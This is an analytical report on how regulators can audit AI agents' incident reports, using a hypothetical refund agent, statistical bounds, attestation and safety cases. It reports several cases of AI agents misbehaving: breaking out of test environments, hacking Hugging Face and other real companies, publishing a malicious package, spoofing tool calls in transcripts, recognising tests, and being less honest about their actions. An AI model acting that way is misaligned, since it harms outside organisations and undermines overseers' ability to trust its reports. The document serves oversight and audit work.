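A report can mention an event and still leave out the most important part. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A standing federal order required Cruise to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. According to NHTSA's September 2024 consent order with the company, Cruise's first reports did not disclose the dragging.

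California's motor vehicle department described a similar problem when it suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. It wrote that Cruise had shown it video only up to the car's first stop, and that the department had learned of the car's later movement from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. Either way, the written account was not enough, so for a serious event an authority should also ask for the original record and compare what different agencies received.

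A company can also omit an event because it has not discovered its own part in it. On 16 July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. OpenAI had not yet traced the attack to its own agents. On 21 July, it acknowledged that the incident had happened during an evaluation of its models (OpenAI, 2026). *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), by the software developer Willison, reconstructs the events from a talk by OpenAI. According to this account, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke certain login credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

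Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, based on OpenAI's own technical account, that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. A report that OpenAI sent to a regulator on 17 July could have omitted the attack in good faith.

In the Medicare portal case, OpenAI found the breach, which the affected agency had not noticed. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems first but needed OpenAI's records to identify the agents. An authority therefore needs reports from affected organisations as well as from developers and deployers. It would also help if the authority could send details of an unexplained attack, such as times and stolen credentials, to the main developers and require them to search their logs.

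Even then, investigators could not trust the agents' transcripts without checking them. According to Kainan and Hershman, the independent review of the attack found "tool-call spoofing" in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

### What attestation proves

Even with a complete and unaltered log, the company could miscount the refunds. An auditor can check for this using attestation, which is cryptographic proof that particular software ran on particular hardware. It requires secure hardware, like that in Google's analytics system, which should prevent even the operator from changing the program. The hardware hashes the program as it loads. After the program has run, the hardware signs a statement containing that hash and a hash of the input and output. The auditor checks the signature and compares the program's hash with one computed from the published code.

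For the November report, the regulator could publish a short program that counts refunds above the limit. The company would run it on the log whose hash it had already deposited. A valid statement would show that the program produced 80 when run on that log, and the regulator would not need to see the log.

*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) explains that simple attestation certifies which software is on a device but not what the device later computes. Checking a count therefore requires proof of execution, which also ties the result to a particular run and input.

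Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a system for guardrails, programs that check an agent's replies or actions. They altered the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the agent's reply in 210 trials, and verification detected every change. The guardrail and the agent took 25% to 38% longer to run than on an ordinary server. The server required for this system cost 19 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as a small ordinary one. That could be a significant expense for a busy chatbot, but a monthly count that takes an hour would cost almost nothing.

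Jin and colleagues warn against presenting this as proof of safety. One of their guardrails caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its warnings were wrong. Attestation would prove that the guardrail ran but would not make it more accurate. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that protected hardware will run whatever code it receives. An attested count of 80 could still be too low if the log was incomplete, if the company supplied the wrong limits, or if the program did not recognise split payments.

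If a program's code is secret, an auditor cannot work out what its hash should be, and so learns only that something with a certain hash is running (Imamura, *Attestable Audit*, 2026). Imamura proposes running automated audits of the secret code inside protected hardware and tying their verdicts to the finished program. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a related design for AI models that ties the published test results to hashes of the model and the tests. The refund regulator can avoid the problem by writing the counting program itself.

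The proof also depends on the hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) names three conditions: a sound implementation, an up-to-date list of approved software, and trust in the hardware maker. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that researchers with brief physical access to a server could forge attestations. Intel and AMD say their systems are not meant to resist this kind of attack.

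### Definitions fixed in advance

A company can report accurate numbers and still mislead by choosing what to count. To prevent this, Zhao proposes settling four things before anyone looks at the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

His example is a firm that claims "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. He rewrites this as a claim about every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. The policy requires a person to approve each one beforehand and a separate server to record the approval, with the recipient and the attachment's hash. For one email, the agent's chat window shows that a user clicked to confirm, but the server has no record of approval. That email disproves the claim, provided the server's log is complete. If the firm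 could decide afterwards that a click counts as approval, the email would no longer disprove the claim.

The firm had lost the server log covering the hour of another e-mail while moving its storage. Zhao would call the case "undecidable", name the missing record, and report its loss as a separate finding. The refund regulator could do the same for payments without a recorded limit. Otherwise the company would benefit from losing records, because it could count every unclear payment as proper.

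California let companies testing self-driving cars apply a loose reporting definition themselves. They had to report each year how often the test driver took control because the technology had failed or because safety required it, and each company judged what safety required. Google's first report, for September 2014 to November 2015, listed 341 of these "disengagements". Google also explained that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for reasons it considered routine. The distinction may have been fair, but nobody could check it without seeing the excluded cases.

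Companies could also choose the miles against which they compared their disengagements, so a company could lower its rate by driving on easy roads. It could also discourage its drivers from taking control, which would lower the rate but make the tests more dangerous. The refund company could likewise lower its rate by adding shops where the agent pays only trivial refunds. Reporting a separate rate for each range of refund amounts would make this visible.

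NHTSA's crash-reporting order, first issued in June 2021, closes some of these gaps. It covers a crash if the automated system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the system handed control back to the driver just before the crash. A news report, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit is enough to give the company notice of a crash under the order. For the refund agent, an equivalent rule would count any refund on an order that the agent had handled in the previous 24 hours, even if an employee issued the refund. The reporting deadline would be counted from the first complaint from a shop.

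No definition covers every case, so an auditor should also read a sample of what the company left out. Suppose the refund company classified 2,000 payments in November as "goodwill credits" and did not count them as refunds. The auditor reads a random 200 and decides that 10 of them were excessive refunds. That suggests about 100 among all 2,000, with a plausible range of roughly 50 to 180. Adding 100 would more than double the reported total of 80. Payments that the monitor nearly flagged and orders with several refunds are also worth checking.

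### Behaviour that changes under observation

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation to Volkswagen over about 482,000 diesel cars. Their software detected when a car was in an official emissions test and turned the emission controls fully on only then. In ordinary driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory results were accurate, but they showed little about the cars' emissions on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy when they measured emissions during ordinary driving.

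Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI agent might behave differently in tests without anyone having intended it. Rao and colleagues noted that some models have detected that they were being tested. Models don't do so reliably, but a good test result does not show whether the model recognised the test. A monitor that can read a model's written reasoning is more likely to notice when it does, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists more monitoring of such reasoning among the company's plans. However, written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its output, and future models may write down less of their reasoning.

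An authority can check whether an agent behaves better in tests than in ordinary use by comparing its error rates in the two. In November the refund agent made one excessive refund in every 4,000. At that rate, it would make about five excessive refunds in 20,000 in a test shop, and the chance of it making none is under 1%. A perfect score would therefore suggest that the test did not represent real use, though it would not show why. The agent might have recognised the test, or the test orders might have been easier.

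People also change their behaviour when they expect an inspection. Staff approved the refund agent's requests in a median of four seconds in November. If the regulator announced that it would examine January's approvals, staff would probably take longer that month. The regulator could instead choose a past month at random, because staff could no longer change how they had handled those requests. If the company had deposited hashes of its records throughout that month, it also could not rewrite them undetected.

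### Who audits and who pays

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what its agents had done. They published 91 pages, while OpenAI's own technical report had 37. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The warning signs that Axios describes came weeks before the breach, so most probably fell outside that period. The analysis of that week may be excellent, but OpenAI chose who reviewed its agents' behaviour and which dates they covered.

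OpenAI also claims in its technical report that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. An auditor could test this by running those guardrails on the stored records, including records of ordinary activity to see how many false alarms they raised. The auditor would need access to the guardrails as well as the logs, and OpenAI would have little reason to include the test in a review if it expected the guardrails to fail.

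An auditor whom the company selects and pays also risks losing the contract by reporting bad news. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment that tested a remedy for this in pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

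Pollution is easier to measure than an agent's conduct, so the result may not carry over fully. Still, the arrangement would suit the refund agent. Companies that run payment agents would contribute to a fund in proportion to what their agents pay out. The regulator would assign an auditor and set the scope, and a second auditor would recheck a few cases. Random assignment would be harder with few qualified auditors, because many of them may already work for the companies they would audit.

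The audit needs more than one kind of expertise. A financial auditor can match payments with a ledger, and a security specialist can check hashes and attestations. Someone with experience of AI systems has to judge whether the tests resemble ordinary use. The regulator should decide what counts as a violation, because an auditor who could change the definition could also change the result.

### When bad news is expensive

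If a regulator fined the refund company for every excessive refund it reported, the company would have an incentive to find fewer. Suppose the fine is 1,000 dollars per refund and the agent made 100 excessive refunds in November. The company would pay 80,000 dollars if its monitor caught 80% of them, but only 40,000 if it caught 40%, even though the agent's behaviour was the same.

The same fine would encourage the company to hide what it found. If audits uncover one hidden refund in ten, hiding a refund is cheaper on average than reporting it unless the penalty for hiding it is above 10,000 dollars. For reporting to be cheaper, the penalty for hiding an event multiplied by the chance of discovery has to exceed the penalty for reporting it. Matching every payment with the processor's ledger would raise the chance of discovery, so the regulator could use smaller penalties.

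The penalties against Cruise were for its reporting, not for the crash itself, which began with another driver's car. Its consent order with NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty. In November 2024 the company also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. An authority can punish false reports in this way without penalising companies that report honestly.

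The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs, goes further. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. The refund regulator could likewise waive the fine if a company reports an excessive refund on time and corrects it, though the company would still have to repay the shop.

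Neither approach deals with a company that avoids looking for problems. NHTSA cautions that some carmakers' vehicles send back much more crash data than others, so a maker with better data may report more crashes because it learns of more. If the public or a regulator treats its higher count as a sign of worse cars, other makers have a reason not to improve their data. For the refund agent, the regulator could set a minimum sensitivity for the company's monitor and test it each month with planted cases. A company whose monitor missed too many would face a penalty even if it had reported every refund it found.

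## How far a clean report is evidence of safety

Suppose the refund company reports a month with no serious events, such as the agent e-mailing a shop's customer list to a stranger, and the checks for tampering and omission find nothing. The agent could still have a fault that causes such an event once in a million tasks. At that rate, more than a third of months would pass without one. The regulator therefore needs to know which failure rates a clean month rules out.

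### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of a serious event in one task. If the tasks are independent, the chance that n of them all pass without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

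Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the refund agent's 1,000,000 tasks, the bound is 3 per million. An agent with that rate would cause three serious events a month on average, and none in about one month out of 20.

The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate of the rate, which could be zero. The chance that the true rate is below the bound isn't necessarily 95%, because it depends on what the regulator already knew about the agent. Suppose the regulator thinks the agent might cause either 0.1 or 3 serious events per million tasks. The better agent would have a 90% chance of a clean month and the worse one a 5% chance, so a clean month multiplies the odds in favour of the better agent by about 18. If the worse agent would cause only one event per million tasks, a clean month multiplies the odds by only 2.5. A clean month is therefore good evidence that an agent isn't bad,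 but weak evidence that it is very good rather than mediocre.

### Missed events and clustered failures

If the company's monitor has a sensitivity of 50%, the company will see only half of the serious events. Seeing none in a million tasks then rules out only rates above 6 per million:

p ≈ 3 / (n × sensitivity)

A month of clean reports puts no upper limit on the number of defects if the monitor catches none of them, as with the ordering agent's pass-or-fail check, which missed all 23.

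The rule also treats the million tasks as a million separate trials. In practice, all the tasks at one shop share the same instructions, tools and limits, so a fault that affects one of them is likely to affect others. Statisticians describe this with a correlation. At 0, a failure at a shop reveals nothing about the shop's other tasks, and at 1, either all of them fail or none do. A standard approximation called the design effect shows how much information the clustering costs. For 100 tasks per shop and a correlation of 0.1, it is:

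1 + (tasks per shop − 1) × correlation = 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9

The million tasks then count for only about 92,000 independent ones, and the bound rises from 6 to about 65 per million.

This last figure is rough and probably too high. The design effect describes the uncertainty of an average and is less accurate for a count of zero. If a faulty shop has several failures, the monitor also gets several chances to catch one. A more detailed model, in which each shop has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution with the same correlation of 0.1, gives a bound of about 17 per million.

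| Assumptions (each row adds to the one above, except the last) | Upper bound after a clean month, per million tasks | After a clean year at the same shops |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tasks, perfect monitor | 3 | 0.25 |
| Monitor catches half of events | 6 | 0.5 |
| Failures cluster, using the design effect | 65 | 60 |
| Failures cluster, using the beta distribution instead | 17 | 8 |

When failures cluster in particular shops, more months of data from the same shops add little. A shop where the agent works well will probably have another good month, but that is almost no evidence about a shop with different instructions. The company would learn more by watching new shops. All the one-month bounds also hold only if the company can examine every task. If 2,000 of its 10,000 shops forbid logging, each bound rises by a quarter and applies only to the other 8,000.

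Some harms are so serious that a regulator might want evidence that they occur in fewer than 1 in 10 million tasks. By the rule of three, this would take 30 million clean tasks, or two and a half years of the refund agent's work. If only half of such harms are detected, it would take five years, even without clustering. The company replaced the agent's model in November 2026 and would probably replace it several more times in those five years.

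### An apparently clean record at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows how misleading an absence of reports can be. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found six in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's real systems.

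If someone had treated the earlier lack of reports as a clean record of 141,006 runs, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 21 break-ins per million. The review found 43 per million, about twice that bound. The bound was wrong because nobody had yet looked for break-ins in those runs.

In each test, the model had to break into a fictional computer system and find hidden text. It was told that it had no internet access, but a faulty configuration had left the connection open. One fictional company had the same name as a real website, and in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and extracted login credentials. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target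 was real. The six runs made up three separate incidents, and four of the runs had the same cause. The design effect adjusts for this kind of clustering.

The tests used models without the safeguards that Anthropic adds before release. According to Anthropic, those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, so the rate cannot be applied to ordinary use. The delay in finding the incidents is more relevant to reporting. The earliest dated from April, and the evidence was in Anthropic's records the whole time, but Anthropic started its review only on 23 July. It had identified all three incidents by the next day.

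An authority could not have relied on the affected organisations to report the intrusions. The two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them. The public registry that hosted the malicious package removed it automatically after about an hour, but Anthropic still had to notify the registry's staff of the incident. When a company reports zero events, an authority should therefore ask how many tasks the company searched and what it was looking for.

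### What driverless cars can prove by driving

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to support a claim that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The cars would have to drive billions of miles to show that they were 20% safer than people. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone.

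Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has nearly reached the first distance. It says its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five US cities by the end of June 2026. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so even this record is weak evidence about deaths.

Waymo's record is much stronger evidence about injuries. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than its human benchmark, a 95% reduction. That implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With only three crashes, chance matters, but if the benchmark is right, the true reduction is still plausibly between 85% and 99%. Waymo also reports 357 fewer crashes in which an airbag opened, an 82% reduction.

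The benchmark is harder to get right than the mileage. In *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026), Waymo's Kristofer Kusano explains that the company selects human crashes by vehicle type, road type and location, so that it does not compare city taxis with lorries on rural motorways. It must also allow for the many crashes that people fail to report, since Waymo has to report even minor contact.

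The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, had the same difficulty in a separate study of about 50 million Waymo miles. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, researchers read 736 federal crash reports on automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police. On that basis, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). If the 22% also holds for Waymo's own reports, counting all of them would raise its rate to about 5.8, which would make its cars look more dangerous than human drivers.

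The results also varied by city. Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often than human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35% less often in San Francisco. In Austin they crashed 4% more often, although IIHS warned that it had little data from there. A regulator in Austin would have reason to wait for more local data.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) summarises other objections from critics. One is that the average for human drivers includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of Waymo's advantage may come from automatic emergency braking and expensive sensors instead of better driving decisions. The average is the right comparison if a robotaxi replaces an average driver, but it cannot show that the software drives better than an attentive person in a new car. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that a company's overall safety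 figures can also serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Crash statistics would leave out, for example, a car that blocks a fire engine without touching it.

David Harkey, the president of IIHS, thinks current data collection is too weak to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. ConsumerAffairs reports that his institute could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because the company voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Other companies do not have to disclose theirs, so an outsider can count their crashes but cannot tell whether the number is high.

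### Why most agents have no human baseline

The police and insurers have recorded human crashes for decades, and governments estimate how far people drive. Drivers also do roughly the same job as the cars that replace them. Few agents have a comparable human baseline. Shop employees surely paid some excessive refunds before the refund agent took over, but most shops probably never counted them. The agent may also handle different cases, because shoppers might complain more often once they can get an immediate reply at any hour.

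The company could create a baseline by sending a random 40,000 refunds to human staff. If the staff were as accurate as the agent, which makes one excessive refund in 4,000, they would make about 10 excessive refunds, but the number could easily fall anywhere from 4 to 17 by chance. The experiment could therefore detect only a large difference between people and the agent, and at three minutes per refund it would take 2,000 hours of work. It would be impractical for serious events that happen a few times in a million tasks.

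An equal average would not show that the agent is as safe as human staff either. A bad update can make the agent fail at 10,000 shops on the same morning, whereas staff at those shops make different mistakes on different days. A regulator without a human baseline can set the highest loss it would tolerate, or compare the agent with its previous version on the same kinds of tasks. That comparison is easy to make, but it shows only whether the agent is improving, and an agent could improve every month and still be worse than the employees it replaced.

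### Dangers that past data does not cover

A record of past behaviour is evidence about the future only if the future resembles the past, and a new version of a model may not behave like the old one. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems explained that the new model was less honest with users about what it had done and more often pressed on with a task without asking for permission. A regulator that had approved the new model because of the old one's record would have approved a worse agent.

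OpenAI's tests caught that problem before release, but tests can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. When a limited number of staff used it, it failed in ways the existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

A new tool creates a similar gap even if the model stays the same. When a shop first connects its refund agent to the loyalty-points account, the agent has completed no tasks with that account. Because n is zero for this tool, the rule of three gives no upper bound on the agent's failure rate with it, however many refunds the agent has paid correctly.

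Attackers create a different difficulty because they choose their methods after seeing what works. Suppose a shopper discovers that a certain sentence makes the agent pay a refund twice, and posts the sentence online. The agent might go from no double payments in a year to thousands in a day, with no change to its software. The clean report for that year was accurate, but nobody had tried the sentence yet. Testing the agent with deliberate attacks gives better evidence here than ordinary use does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continuously try to escape its test environments. Even these attempts cover only the methods the testers think of.

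Some harms are so large that a single one matters more than the monthly rate. The refund agent pays out about 12 million dollars a month. Suppose a fault that would make it pay every refund twice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any month. Its average cost would be 12,000 dollars a month, compared with perhaps 3,000 dollars for the 100 ordinary excessive refunds, if each were 30 dollars too high. Yet a company with this fault would have about a 99% chance of a year without double payments, and if it waited for the first event to learn of the fault, it would lose about 12 million dollars.

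### Where reports fit in a safety case

Because behavioural data has these gaps, an authority also needs other evidence and a way to combine it all. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases for this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes an organised argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to a particular context. A safety case for an agent that pays refunds of up to 50 dollars would therefore not cover the same agent with access to loyalty points.

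OpenAI adopted the idea in September 2026, after several of its agents had escaped their restrictions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. A model can gain new abilities with each training run, which does not normally happen to an aircraft engine with a long record between inspections.

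The guidelines include measures that would make a clean record more informative. They recommend a highly sensitive live monitor, storage that nobody can alter afterwards, and checks on whether a model recognises that it is being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also contain a section on investigating incidents. However, they cover only training, not the use of a finished model by staff or customers. thezvi doubts they would be enough, but thinks implementing them fully would put the industry far ahead of its present practice.

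By 18 November, OpenAI had extended part of this approach to deployment. OpenAI says it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release, so records from each stage can inform the decision about the next. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats monitoring after release and incident investigations as two of several inputs to its risk assessment. That is roughly the right role for behaviour reports, though OpenAI still judges its own evidence.

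For the refund agent, a safety case might have to support five claims:

- The agent rarely causes serious events. Monthly reports are the main evidence, with the corrected upper bound instead of the bare zero.
- The company would notice a serious event. Planted test cases and the payment processor's ledger support this claim, and a clean report depends on it.
- Staff could stop the agent in time. A timed drill would be better evidence than any number of quiet months.
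- No single fault could cause an unacceptable loss. The evidence is a limit outside the agent's control.
- The agent in use is the one that the evidence describes. The company's record of changes supports this.

The fourth claim deals with the fault that pays every refund twice. The agent normally pays about 400,000 dollars a day. If the payment processor refused to pay more than 600,000 dollars a day across all the shops, the fault could cost at most about 300,000 dollars in one day, because half of the money paid would be duplicates. This protection does not depend on how the agent behaved in the past, but it would not stop a customer list from leaking.

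A safety case also shows which claims a bad report would weaken. If the monitor fails its monthly test, the second claim fails, and the first loses most of its support because the company can no longer trust the monitor's count. The claims about the drill and the payment limit still hold, so the regulator might let the agent keep paying small refunds while the company repairs the monitor.

### When to investigate, restrict or extend permission

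An authority should decide how it will respond to different figures before it sees them. Otherwise it may find reasons to excuse a popular agent or punish an unpopular one. The thresholds in the next table are illustrative and use November's figures of 80 excessive refunds among 320,000 logged refunds.

| What the report shows | Response | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 or fewer than 60 excessive refunds in a month with similar volume | Inquiry | An explanation that the logs support |
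| One serious event, or a payment in the processor's ledger that is missing from the log without a known reason | Immediate inquiry | The company identifies the cause and searches for similar cases |
| A serious event with a cause that may exist at other shops | Restriction: staff approve the affected actions | A repair, followed by tests of the same failure |
| The monitor catches fewer than half of the planted cases | Restriction: no new tools or higher limits | The monitor passes a new set of cases |
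| A new model or tool | The old permissions stay or shrink, and the count for the affected claims starts again | New tests and a limited trial |
| A clean trial of a size agreed in advance, with a working monitor and a limit on losses | Wider permission, in stages | Any of the findings above |

The first rule includes low counts because a broken monitor can produce the same low count as an improved agent. If nothing had changed, the count would still fall outside 60 to 100 by chance in about one month out of 50, or more often if failures cluster. An inquiry should therefore start with a request for logs rather than an accusation.

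The regulator does not need proof of a fault before it restricts an agent. It can compare the cost of the restriction with the loss that the restriction might prevent:

restrict if: chance of a real fault × loss prevented > cost of the restriction

Suppose a week of staff approvals would cost 20,000 dollars, and a suspected fault could cost 400,000 dollars in that week. Requiring approval is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 5%, provided the approvals would prevent the loss. Staff who approve each request in four seconds would prevent little of it.

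The company can decide in advance what happens if nobody responds to an urgent alert. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports a rule under which OpenAI halts a flagged process unless someone confirms within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The refund agent pays about 280 refunds in half an hour, worth around 8,000 dollars, so the same rule would limit the damage from a payment fault. An e-mail with a customer list would be sent within a second, so the monitor would have to block it first.

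A restriction should end when new evidence answers the concern that led to it, not merely after a quiet period. OpenAI says that after pausing access to its long-running model, it built tests from the failures it had seen, added monitoring of whole tasks and gave users more control before restoring limited access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, the company also held back its largest planned training run until smaller runs could provide more evidence of alignment. In both cases OpenAI imposed the restriction on itself and judged when the evidence was sufficient. An outside authority would need to see the same evidence to reach its own view.

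The regulator should be most cautious about a clean report when a company uses it to request wider permission, because the company can choose when to ask. Suppose the refund agent causes three serious events in an average month. The chance that a given month is clean is only 5%, but if the company waited for a clean month before applying for a higher refund limit, it would have a 46% chance of success within a year. The regulator should therefore fix the start and length of a trial beforehand and count all the events in it.

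The size of the trial determines what a clean result can support. Suppose 500 shops try a higher limit for a month and the agent completes 50,000 tasks with it. With a sensitivity of 80% and a design effect of 10.9, a trial with no serious events would support a rate below about 1 in 1,200 tasks. That might be enough evidence to raise the limit from 50 to 100 dollars, since each mistake would be small and the shop could often recover the money. It would be far too little evidence to let the agent change the bank accounts that receive the refunds, because one such error could misdirect many payments before anyone noticed.
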